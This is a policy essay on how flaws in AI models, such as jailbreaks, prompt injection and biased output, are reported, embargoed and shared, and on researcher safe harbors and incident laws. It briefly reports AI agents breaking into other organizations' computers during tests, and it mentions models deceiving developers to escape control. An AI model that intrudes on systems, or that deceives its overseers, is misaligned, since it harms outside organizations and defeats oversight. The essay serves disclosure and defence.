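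On day 20, B finishes its filter and announces it in a blog post that includes the prompt. Attackers can use the published prompt against C for 10 days, D for 20 and E for 40, a total of 70 days. Under the plan, they could have used it only against E, for 15 days. Publication might make the remaining developers hurry. If they all worked two and a half times as fast, roughly the effect that Arora and colleagues estimated for software, the total would fall from 70 days to 28. But the same speedup under the plan would have cut E's 15 days to 6.

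B may have had a good reason to publish. If B saw in its logs that criminals were already using the prompt, a long wait would have left users uninformed without keeping the prompt from attackers. In that case B should have told the coordinator, who could have moved the date for all five.

After B's post, the coordinator can no longer keep the prompt secret. It can immediately warn C, D and E, suggest that they block the exact prompt while they build a better filter, and publish a note listing which companies have a fix. It can punish B only by notifying it later next time, which would mainly hurt B's users. It would do better to get all five companies to agree at the start that any of them may announce its own fix early, but none will publish the prompt before the common date.

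*Designing Vultron* (Householder, 2022) sets out CERT/CC's protocol for cases that involve many parties. Vultron separately tracks what each participant has done with the report, whether an embargo is in force, and what has happened to the vulnerability, such as whether a fix exists or attackers are exploiting the flaw. On day 20 of the example, B has deployed its fix, D has accepted the report but has nothing to deploy, and the embargo is over for all five because the prompt is public. A coordinator who tracked only B's progress might wrongly close the case.

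Vultron fits AI less well where it treats a fix as either ready or not ready. A filter that stops the malware prompt in nine attempts out of ten falls between the two. The five developers would have to agree on how low the failure rate must be before the flaw counts as fixed, and they may have made different promises to their users.

### Using the existing security coordinators

CERT/CC has the most experience with such cases. According to its *CVD Guide*, it was chartered in 1988 to help experts communicate about security problems and to serve as a central point for identifying and correcting vulnerabilities. In the summer of 2023, researchers at the Carnegie Mellon institute that houses CERT/CC decided that AI urgently needed its own response team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*. The institute's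 director, Paul Nielsen, said its research "reinforces the need for a coordination center in the AI ecosystem" (Carnegie Mellon University).

One of the AI cases that CERT/CC published in early 2025 concerned PandasAI, a tool in which an attacker could use prompt injection to run code. Another covered several vulnerabilities in how PyTorch Lightning, a software library for training models, loaded saved data. CERT/CC also published notes on jailbreaks, including the two that worked on most of the leading chatbots. It therefore accepts more than conventional software bugs, but all these cases involve someone getting past a protection. Longpre and colleagues classify its form as accepting only vulnerabilities, so the biased image generator would probably not qualify.

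The note on the two chatbot jailbreaks also shows how hard it is to treat companies equally. CERT/CC contacted the seven companies over 33 days and then published on a single date, so the first company had 50 days to prepare and the last had 17. CERT/CC may have had a good reason, such as learning late that another chatbot had the flaw. Still, a common publication date gives every company the same amount of time only if the coordinator finds all the affected companies at the start.

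In January 2025, the US agency CISA released a playbook for the companies, federal agencies and foreign governments in its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (CISA, 2025). These partners can voluntarily share details of an AI security incident or vulnerability. According to the playbook, CISA staff then triage and analyze the information, add what they know from other sources and bring in more partners if necessary. A partner that uses the public web form also has to email a representative of the collaborative, so even CISA's own channels need some manual coordination.

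CISA's role in AI policy is uncertain. The White House's new AI task force says it will protect Americans from AI's cybersecurity risks, but *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports that CISA has been absent from public discussions of the task force. Experts told Geller that without CISA, the task force could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators. The task force also seems more interested in attacks that use AI than in flaws in AI models. On November 12, it discussed how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which cites Reuters.

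A federal "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" will work with AI companies and infrastructure operators to find and fix software vulnerabilities on a large scale, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). That would help a project like curl, which has more reports than it can handle, but it would not obviously help a finder whose jailbreak works on five chatbots.

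MITRE is useful mainly for keeping records, in the CVE list and in ATLAS, its catalog of attacks on AI.

These three organizations are a good choice for a flaw such as a prompt injection that works on several companies' agents. Vendors know them, their staff have handled embargoes for decades, and a CVE identifier lets customers track the flaw. They are less suited to a report that a chatbot confirms invented court cases, because handling it requires a reviewer who understands law and a developer willing to discuss failure rates.

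### Building a center for AI flaws

A new center could hire those reviewers. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or AI-ISAC. ISACs let companies, usually in a single industry, warn each other about threats. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the plan gave the job of creating the center to the White House cyber director, an AI standards center in the Commerce Department, and the Department of Homeland Security.

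In February 2026, government and industry were still discussing an AI information-sharing center, and Nick Andersen of CISA told reporters that he did not know when it would be complete (Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026)). IT-ISAC, the existing center for technology companies, had argued in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* against starting from scratch. Its argument is reasonable for threats such as criminal groups that attack AI companies, since those companies can already exchange warnings about them. It is weaker for flaws in a model's behavior, which existing ISACs have had little reason to study.

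A finder could easily contact the wrong organization because the federal AI-ISAC project shares its name with a separate one. An association of information-sharing groups opened the other AI-ISAC at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida in October 2025, according to EIN Presswire's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025).

SAFE, the exchange for AI incidents that an industry alliance proposed in August 2026, has more detailed plans. The Linux Foundation's original announcement, *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), describes a draft for public comment, not a working platform. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still lists SAFE as a request for comments.

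The draft would require members to report certain incidents, such as an AI system entering another organization's computers without permission or exposing confidential information. They would also have to report some near misses and preserve prompts, tool calls and records of what the agent did. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) and Cybersecurity Dive give the proposed deadlines:

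- as soon as possible for warning affected organizations, with a limit of 72 hours for telling customers about a credible data exposure
- four business days for a first confidential report to SAFE
- 30 days for a preliminary public report, where appropriate
- 90 days for an update on repairs

These rules would have suited the break-ins during Irregular's tests, which four AI companies disclosed separately. If all four had belonged to SAFE, each would have had four business days to file a report, and an analyst could have connected the cases long before the last company went public. The companies also could not have withheld reports on the grounds that their models treated the targets as simulated, because under the draft, "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable."

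But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined the alliance as of August, so the exchange would have missed most of that case. The alliance includes Amazon, according to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Alliance Drafts SAFE Guidelines for Sharing AI Incident Data*. It also includes Hugging Face, which helped draft the proposal after OpenAI's models had hacked the company. Hugging Face knows what information an affected company needs, but SAFE cannot get that information from developers that do not join the alliance.

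SAFE takes NASA's aviation safety system as its model. Pilots report mistakes and near misses to NASA in confidence, and analysts look for patterns across the reports. This model suits incidents well, but it is less suited to flaws found before anything happens. The draft invites independent researchers to take part, but a researcher who found a jailbreak that no one had used would have no incident to report, and the one who found the biased image generator would have neither an incident nor a security problem. A center for every kind of flaw would need a wider mandate than SAFE's.

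### Sharing among developers

Developers already have one private channel, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, members may tell each other about flaws such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data, about people who try to break into or manipulate models, and about capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons.

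The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* (February 2026) reports that Forum members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, information about security vulnerabilities, and improved safety protocols. The Forum set up legal and technical arrangements to keep the exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property, and comply with antitrust law. It has also used its information-sharing agreement to develop test data and guidance on requests that could serve harmless or dangerous purposes in biology and cybersecurity.

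This seems to conflict with Longpre and colleagues' conclusion that there is little evidence of developers sharing reports with competitors. Both may be right, since Longpre and colleagues studied what happens to reports from outside finders, and the Forum's exchanges are secret. The Forum does not say how many cases there have been or whether an outsider's report has ever led a second company to fix its model. An outsider who reports a jailbreak to one member therefore cannot know whether the others have heard about it.

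The Forum is probably the best place to report a jailbreak that gives real help with a biological weapon. Nobody should publish the prompt, the few companies with the strongest models can act on it quickly, and they have already agreed on how to handle it. The Forum is much less suitable for a flaw that embarrasses its members without threatening public safety, because the agreement is voluntary and outsiders cannot tell whether members have ignored a report.

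The Forum's membership is also a limitation. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other developers of advanced models. A small company that runs a modified open-weight model would have to wait, although its users might have the same problem. In a May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) also calls for clearer protections for those who share information. Members that feel legally exposed may withhold the most useful details.

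### A network with nobody in charge

The remaining option is to connect the existing organizations instead of choosing one. Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI to link developers, coordinators and public databases without replacing them. A network can accept reports of flaws that no security body wants to handle. For example, if a finder reports that image generators from three companies draw nearly every surgeon as a man, the three developers can receive the evidence and a public database can record the pattern. Other developers can then check their own models for it.

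It could fail in the malware example. If the finder sends the report to two developers, CERT/CC and a database, all four might assume that another recipient is testing other chatbots and negotiating a date. A database is not set up to negotiate an embargo, and a developer has little reason to. The two developers whose chatbots the finder tested could fix their models while the other three never hear of the prompt.

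It would help if every report sent to several recipients named one of them as the lead and the others could see who it was. The lead would have a few days to accept the job or pass it to someone else. CERT/CC could lead on most security flaws, and the Frontier Model Forum could help it reach developers quickly. For bias or false legal advice, the lead could be a university group or a nonprofit with relevant expertise, if it had the money and staff.

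| Model | What exists in late 2026 | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing security coordinators | CERT/CC, CISA and MITRE all take AI reports | Prompt injection in several companies' agents | Little provision for bias or false answers |
| Dedicated center | A draft of SAFE and plans for a federal AI-ISAC | Similar incidents at companies that would not compare notes | It needs members before it can help |
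| Sharing among developers | The Frontier Model Forum's agreement | Jailbreaks for biological weapons | Outsiders cannot check what members do |
| Distributed network | FLARE-AI, with some working connections, and public databases | Biased images from several generators | Nobody has to take charge |

The example of the five developers suggests starting with CERT/CC, because it can already contact rival companies, hold an embargo and publish a note without their permission. A new center would be worth building for the flaws CERT/CC turns away. If it also took over security cases, finders would have one more place to choose from, and the companies would have to learn to trust a second coordinator.

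### Who may see an unfixed flaw

A coordinator needs to know about flaws before the public does, which makes it a target for attackers. If a center received ten valid reports a day and each flaw took 45 days to fix, it would hold reports of about 450 unfixed flaws at any time, and an attacker who broke in once could use all of them. FLARE-AI avoids this risk by not keeping reports by default, but a coordinator needs a record of a case to negotiate over it.

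Once the affected developers have the full method and have confirmed that it works, however, the center could delete its own copy and keep only a short description, the list of companies and the agreed date. A description is usually enough to recognize a possible duplicate, and a developer can check whether the two methods match. The center could keep the most dangerous prompts on a computer with no internet connection. Reports about biased images would rarely need such protection, since a thief could do little with them.

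Governments are a harder case. SAFE's draft would admit them only as "non-controlling observers", according to Axios. The federal clearinghouse gives them a much larger role. The Treasury is to set it up with CISA, representing the Department of Homeland Security, and the NSA, representing the Defense Department, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. The NSA protects American networks but also spies on foreign ones, so it may sometimes benefit from a vulnerability staying unfixed. A prompt injection that takes over people's AI agents would be valuable to a spy agency. A finder in Europe or a developer in China might reasonably refuse to report such a flaw to a body that shares unfixed flaws with the NSA.

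A coordinator could publish a list of the agencies that can see its open cases and promise to tell developers whenever an agency asks for details. Such rules would not satisfy everyone, but distrust does not always prevent cooperation. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, was the only developer to provide a statement for CERT/CC's 2025 jailbreak note, even though CERT/CC has US government funding.

**Downstream deployers**, the companies that build products on someone else's model, also need to know about flaws. A hospital with an appointment chatbot cannot retrain the underlying model, but it can turn off a risky feature. McIlvenny at Carnegie Mellon hopes that CERT/CC's process will reach these companies too. But the more deployers a coordinator tells, the more likely a leak becomes. If it told 1,000 deployers about a jailbreak, and each had an independent 0.1% chance of leaking it, the chance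 of at least one leak would be 63%.

The coordinator should give the full method to those who can fix the flaw and, a few days before publication, tell deployers only what to turn off. It can reach everyone else through the public note. CERT/CC also publishes its notes in a machine-readable format that names the affected products, so a deployer could automatically check them against a list of the models it uses.

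Small developers need help fixing flaws as well as warnings about them. Longpre and colleagues admit that machine-readable reports may favor large organizations, which can afford to connect their systems. A company with six employees may have nobody who can interpret a file full of labelled fields, let alone fix a jailbreak in 45 days. A coordinator could send the company an ordinary email explaining what worked for other developers and, with their permission, share a filter that one of them has already tested.

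### Who pays, and what happens if they stop

The American security coordinators depend heavily on the US government. CERT/CC names CISA as the sponsor of its vulnerability notes. The Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, funded Householder's work on Vultron, and the Defense Department sponsors the institute that employs CERT/CC's staff. CISA also pays MITRE to run the CVE list. Finders may not realize that a single budget decision could affect all three organizations.

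The CVE program nearly lost its funding in April 2025. MITRE's contract was due to expire on April 16, and the day before, MITRE warned the program's board that the service might be interrupted. CISA extended the contract at the last moment. Several board members announced a nonprofit, the CVE Foundation, that they hoped could take over the program and end its dependence on a single government sponsor.

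An interruption would have disrupted the numbering of new vulnerabilities. Without a working authority to settle who assigns which number, two companies could have given the same flaw different identifiers, and a hospital could have patched the flaw under one identifier without realizing that it had also dealt with the other. The existing entries would have survived, because anyone can download the list and many organizations keep copies.

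Losing an AI coordinator during a case could be worse, since nobody outside the case has a copy of its records. Suppose the coordinator in the malware example closed on day 15. The five developers would still have the prompt. But if they had communicated only through the coordinator, they might not know who the others were or whether the date still applied, so B would have even less reason to wait.

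Funding from several governments, foundations and AI companies would make the coordinator less likely to close suddenly. Developers could pay in proportion to their revenue, with small ones taking part for free. No company should be able to withdraw its share because it disliked a published note, and fixing contributions several years in advance would help prevent this.

More funders would not eliminate the risk, so each case also needs a way to continue without the coordinator. At the start, the coordinator could give the finder and every developer the list of participants, the publication date and the name of a substitute. Some developers may not want rivals to know they have the flaw. For them, the coordinator could leave a sealed copy of the list with the substitute, who would open it only if the coordinator stopped responding.

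## Whether finders need legal protection and developers need legal duties

The reporting schemes described so far mostly depend on developers choosing to read reports and not to punish finders for testing their models. Some researchers therefore want legal protection for finders. Whether the law should also require developers to accept reports is a separate dispute, because a developer could promise not to sue finders and still ignore their reports.

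### What a finder risks

A finder who gets a chatbot to write malware in order to report the flaw has probably already broken the developer's usage policy, which lists what people may not ask a model to do. Breaking that policy also violates the terms of service, the contract that every user accepts, so the company can close the account or sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much of the published research on jailbreaks.

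**Account bans** are the best-documented risk. The same researchers knew of OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspending accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, an image-generator company, repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its model reproduced other people's work. It also blocked credit cards and email addresses. The lost subscriptions can add up to hundreds of dollars, and for an academic, a ban can end every other project that uses the model.

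**Computer-misuse law** is a vaguer threat because it is unclear how it applies to someone who only types prompts. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) allows lawsuits against people who access a computer without authorization or exceed their authorized access, and many violations are also crimes. OpenAI has already argued, in its copyright dispute with the New York Times, that the newspaper's testing of its model amounted to hacking.

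Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Software can be such a work, so researchers worried that getting around a model's safeguards might violate it.

More than 350 AI researchers and professionals signed an open letter saying that legal risks were deterring this kind of research, according to the Hacking Policy Council (2024), which campaigns for legal protection of security research. The letter is evidence that the worry is common, but not of how many reports the worry has prevented. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that their own evidence comes from people who did the research anyway, and plenty of people post jailbreaks on social media under the same terms of service. The lack of protection may therefore affect which flaws people study and whom they tell more than it affects the total number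 of reports. The 2024 paper describes researchers choosing milder subjects and sharing results only with close contacts, which would keep developers from learning about the most serious flaws.

### What a safe harbor can waive

Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make two promises. Under a *legal safe harbor*, the developer would agree not to sue people who follow its disclosure policy in good faith. Under a *technical safe harbor*, it would make reasonable efforts not to penalize their accounts, offer an appeal, and reinstate anyone it suspended by mistake. Both would cover every kind of output that the usage policy prohibits, not just security flaws. In return, finders would avoid harming users, stop if they reach other people's data, and keep vulnerabilities confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

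| Risk | What the developer can promise | What the promise leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of the terms of service | To waive the terms for research under its policy | Conduct that the policy does not allow |
| Account ban | To protect good-faith accounts and hear appeals | Lost access while an appeal is pending |
| Lawsuit over computer misuse or copyright | Not to sue, and to treat the testing as authorized | Lawsuits from anyone else |
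| Criminal prosecution | To confirm that it authorized the testing | The prosecutor's decision |

A company cannot waive criminal law. Its authorization may help a finder who faces a charge of unauthorized access, but it cannot legalize generating child sexual abuse material. The US Department of Justice said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. Because this is a policy, not a statute, a later administration could withdraw it. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne says the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). A finder who tests an image generator for bias, for instance, may not be doing security research.

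The protection a safe harbor offers also depends on its definition of good faith. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith. The disclose.io project likewise describes safe harbor as protecting people who act in good faith "as the recipient defines it" (*Vulnerability Disclosure Standards & Tools*). Under such wording, a company embarrassed by a finding could withdraw its protection after the finder has relied on it. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* excludes research done for extortion and refers other disagreements to common best practices in security research. That standard is still vague, but an outsider can check the company's decision against it.

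### What developers promise now

Voluntary protection has spread since 2024, though mostly for security research. OpenAI extended its safe harbor to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the 2024 proposal, which suggests that persuasion can work. But *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that companies often blocked safety research through restrictive terms or suspensions. Piao and colleagues found safe harbor clauses in 67% of the disclosure policies that mentioned AI, compared with 18% of the others.

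A safe harbor clause does not necessarily cover AI flaws. IBM's (2025) applies to testing for "a security flaw or vulnerability", so it probably would not protect someone studying biased answers. Anthropic's disclosure policy, as quoted by CyberScoop, expects finders to do only what is "minimally required" to prove that a vulnerability exists. That limit is sensible for a website vulnerability but would be a poor rule for model behavior, which can take hundreds of attempts to measure.

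In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) announced a standard safe harbor for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith testing and to support researchers if someone else does. They can display a banner on their HackerOne profile, so a finder can check for protection before testing. Adoption is voluntary, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond when CyberScoop asked for comment.

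The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, contains a stronger promise. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable models. They also agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, over testing or publication, as long as the evaluators meet conditions such as protecting user data. A developer normally cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days. But the promise covers evaluators chosen through a selection process, so it does little to protect a lawyer who happens to notice that a chatbot's output describes invented cases as real. The code is also voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025.

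### The US Copyright Office's decision

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions from Section 1201 on the advice of the Copyright Office. Security research already has one. AI researchers asked for another to cover work on bias, toxic output and similar problems, and the Librarian refused in October 2024.

The reasons were better for researchers than the result. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register of Copyrights, who runs the office, concluded that Section 1201 probably did not apply to the methods researchers had described:

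- Someone who opens a new account after a ban still logs in with valid credentials, and most district courts do not regard that as circumvention.
- A program that slows its requests to stay within a rate limit is complying with the limit. Switching internet addresses to avoid one did not appear to be circumvention either.
- A model's safeguards do not work like a lock, because a nearly infinite variety of prompts can pass them. The system also processes a jailbreak in the same way as any other prompt.

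Hacking the login system itself could still break the law, and the Register added that concluding that Section 1201 did not cover a method did not mean approving of it.

The Register also thought an exemption would not solve the researchers' main problem, which was that companies control access to their own services. She quoted the 2024 safe harbor paper against its supporters because it acknowledges that legal protection does not prevent account suspensions.

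In the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra argue that researchers threatened under Section 1201 can now cite the Copyright Office's reasoning in their defense. They warn that breaking encryption for research unrelated to security probably remains illegal, and that the decision does not address the CFAA. The decision may not settle the copyright question either, because a court could find that some prompts count as circumvention. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on these exemptions, believed that some could and supported an exemption, according to the Federal Register (2024).

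The Librarian agreed that the subject needed attention from Congress and called the copyright process "ill-suited" to such questions. The next round of exemptions is under way. Supporters' first comments are due on December 7, 2026, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). The new three-year period begins in October 2027.

### People who falsely claim to be researchers

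Developers worry that a safe harbor would give criminals an excuse. Anyone whose account is suspended for requesting malware could say they were testing the safeguards.

Longpre and colleagues reply that protection can depend on what people did instead of who they say they are. A finder who reports the malware prompt promptly, tells nobody else and attacks no one meets the conditions for protection. The developer makes no such promise to someone who sells the malware, and can still sue them.

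This works well for lawsuits, because a court looks at the evidence afterwards, but less well for account bans. A developer that sees 50 requests for malware has to decide whether to cut off access before it knows what the user will do with the answers. If the requests concern a biological weapon, the developer cannot take back the instructions after learning that the user acted in bad faith. Developers therefore have good reason to approve testers in advance for the most dangerous subjects, as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

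For everything else, developers could suspend first and review quickly. Suppose automated checks suspend 1,000 accounts a week, including 30 that belong to researchers, and 200 of the other users falsely claim to be researchers. Checking all 230 claims at 20 minutes each would take about 77 hours a week, or two full-time employees, which a large company can afford. The reviewers would look for logs, a draft report or earlier disclosures, and could ask a user to submit the finding before restoring access.

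The 2024 proposal would also let universities or nonprofits vouch for researchers and take responsibility for any misuse under their access keys. This would reduce developers' work and make it harder for them to favor friendly researchers. But it would also favor people with institutional connections, so an appeals process should stay open to newcomers like Farley, the DEF CON prizewinner.

### What developers must report by law

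Several laws now require AI developers to report serious events to governments. Very few require them to accept a report from a finder.

| Law | Who must report | What they report, and to whom | Must they accept outside flaw reports? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No |
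| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU | Vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting and severe security incidents, to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | Yes, for vulnerabilities, from December 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the most computationally expensive ones | Critical safety incidents, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | No, but they must publish a way to contact them |
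| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | Safety incidents, to a new state office | No |

The **EU AI Act** requires reports of serious incidents "without undue delay". These include deaths, serious harm to health, and violations of laws that protect fundamental rights. The code of practice adds deadlines of two to 15 days for the first report, depending on the harm. It also suggests ways for developers to watch for problems after release, including anonymous reporting channels and bug bounties, but signatories can choose other methods. The Act has a separate incident rule for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

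The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to requiring a disclosure program. Its reporting rules took effect in September 2026, with a first warning due within 24 hours. From December 2027, manufacturers must also have a coordinated disclosure policy and a contact address for vulnerability reports. The act would probably cover a desktop AI assistant and the remote computing it depends on, but it generally would not cover a chatbot that people reach only through a website. The duty is also limited to cybersecurity, so a company could comply fully and still reject the report about the biased image generator.

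SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The RAISE Act allows 72 hours. Under SB 53, members of the public can also report such incidents to the state. The contact that SB 53 requires developers to publish could receive flaw reports, but the law doesn't require anyone to answer them.

disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) compares ten bills from seven states. Four have become law, in California, New York, Illinois and Connecticut. All ten put their duties on large developers, which must typically publish a safety framework, reduce catastrophic risks and report incidents. None creates an offense for researchers, and none has a safe harbor for authorized security research done with the help of a frontier model. The review is mainly about people who use AI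 to test other systems, not people who test the AI itself, but SB 53 has no safe harbor for them either.

Federal law has not filled the gap. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would apply the states' approach to frontier models nationally and override some state AI laws for three years, according to Goodwin's *Congress, State Lawmakers Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026). The House bill on standards for reporting AI flaws, introduced the same month, is closer to what finders need. Neither these two proposals nor those that followed had become law by early December.

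### Reporting harm and preventing it

Incident laws usually apply once something has gone badly wrong, but a flaw report is most useful before then. Suppose a finder emails a developer in March to say that a certain prompt makes its model help with attacks on hospital computers, and the developer never opens the email. In June, criminals use the prompt to shut down several hospitals. California's SB 53 might then require an incident report, but only if the damage is extreme. According to disclose.io, SB 53 and similar measures define catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The developer would not have broken any of the incident rules by ignoring the email in March.

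Under SB 53, developers must report one kind of warning sign even if nobody has been hurt, namely a model deceiving its developer to escape its controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. But the shared package names, the false legal advice and the biased pictures of surgeons would fall far below that threshold.

Incident-reporting laws can discourage developers from looking for flaws. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, and the Cyber Resilience Act's 24-hour deadline starts when the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem. A company that reads every outside report will discover more incidents and have to report more of them, while a company with no channel for outside reports can more easily say it did not know. A duty to receive reports would remove some of that advantage.

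### The arguments over a legal duty

The argument for a legal duty for developers is that voluntary programs leave out the companies that most need them. More than a third of the AI vendors that Piao and colleagues studied had no reporting channel at all. Among the policies that did not mention AI, only 31% told finders when to expect a response or a fix. OpenAI changed its safe harbor when researchers asked, but researchers can't persuade a company that never replies to them.

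People who would rather wait to legislate argue that there is no agreed definition of a flaw. A law that fines companies for mishandling flaws has to define them, and legislators might choose a definition that researchers soon regret. The Cyber Resilience Act's focus on security shows how this can happen. The objection is strong against a duty to fix flaws but much weaker against a duty to receive reports, because a company can publish an address and acknowledge reports without defining a valid flaw.

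A company could also comply with a duty only on paper, by publishing a policy and sending automated replies but never reading a report, as may have happened with Barton-Cooper's email to SpaceXAI. Legislators could make this harder to do by requiring annual figures on how many reports a company received, how many a person assessed and how long that took. A regulator could also send a few test reports of known flaws and check how the company responded.

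Badly written duties can hurt finders too. disclose.io worries that developers with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks will refuse more requests from legitimate security testers. It presents this as an inference and notes that developers were refusing such requests before the bills existed. Connecticut's law reduces the problem by defining a cyberattack as access without authorization, which excludes authorized tests. But a developer could still block an authorized tester, or accept a report and then close the finder's account, so a law that requires developers to accept reports should also prohibit them from suing or banning people for good-faith testing.

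The last objection is cost. CCIA's *State Artificial Intelligence Landscape 2025* (2025), from a trade association of technology companies, warns that state bills on advanced models could place "a significant compliance burden" on developers and stifle innovation. In 2025, Virginia's governor vetoed a bill on high-risk AI, saying it would put "an especially onerous burden on smaller firms and startups" (Engine's *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork*). Both objected to much broader rules than a duty to read reports. An email address for reports costs almost nothing, but reading them can take a great deal of work, as the curl project found.

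Exempting small developers would solve that problem but leave their users unprotected. New York's law applies to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, and many of the vendors with no reporting channel are probably much smaller. Legislators could instead require large developers to assess and answer reports themselves, and let small ones name a coordinator to receive reports for them and forward only those it has confirmed.
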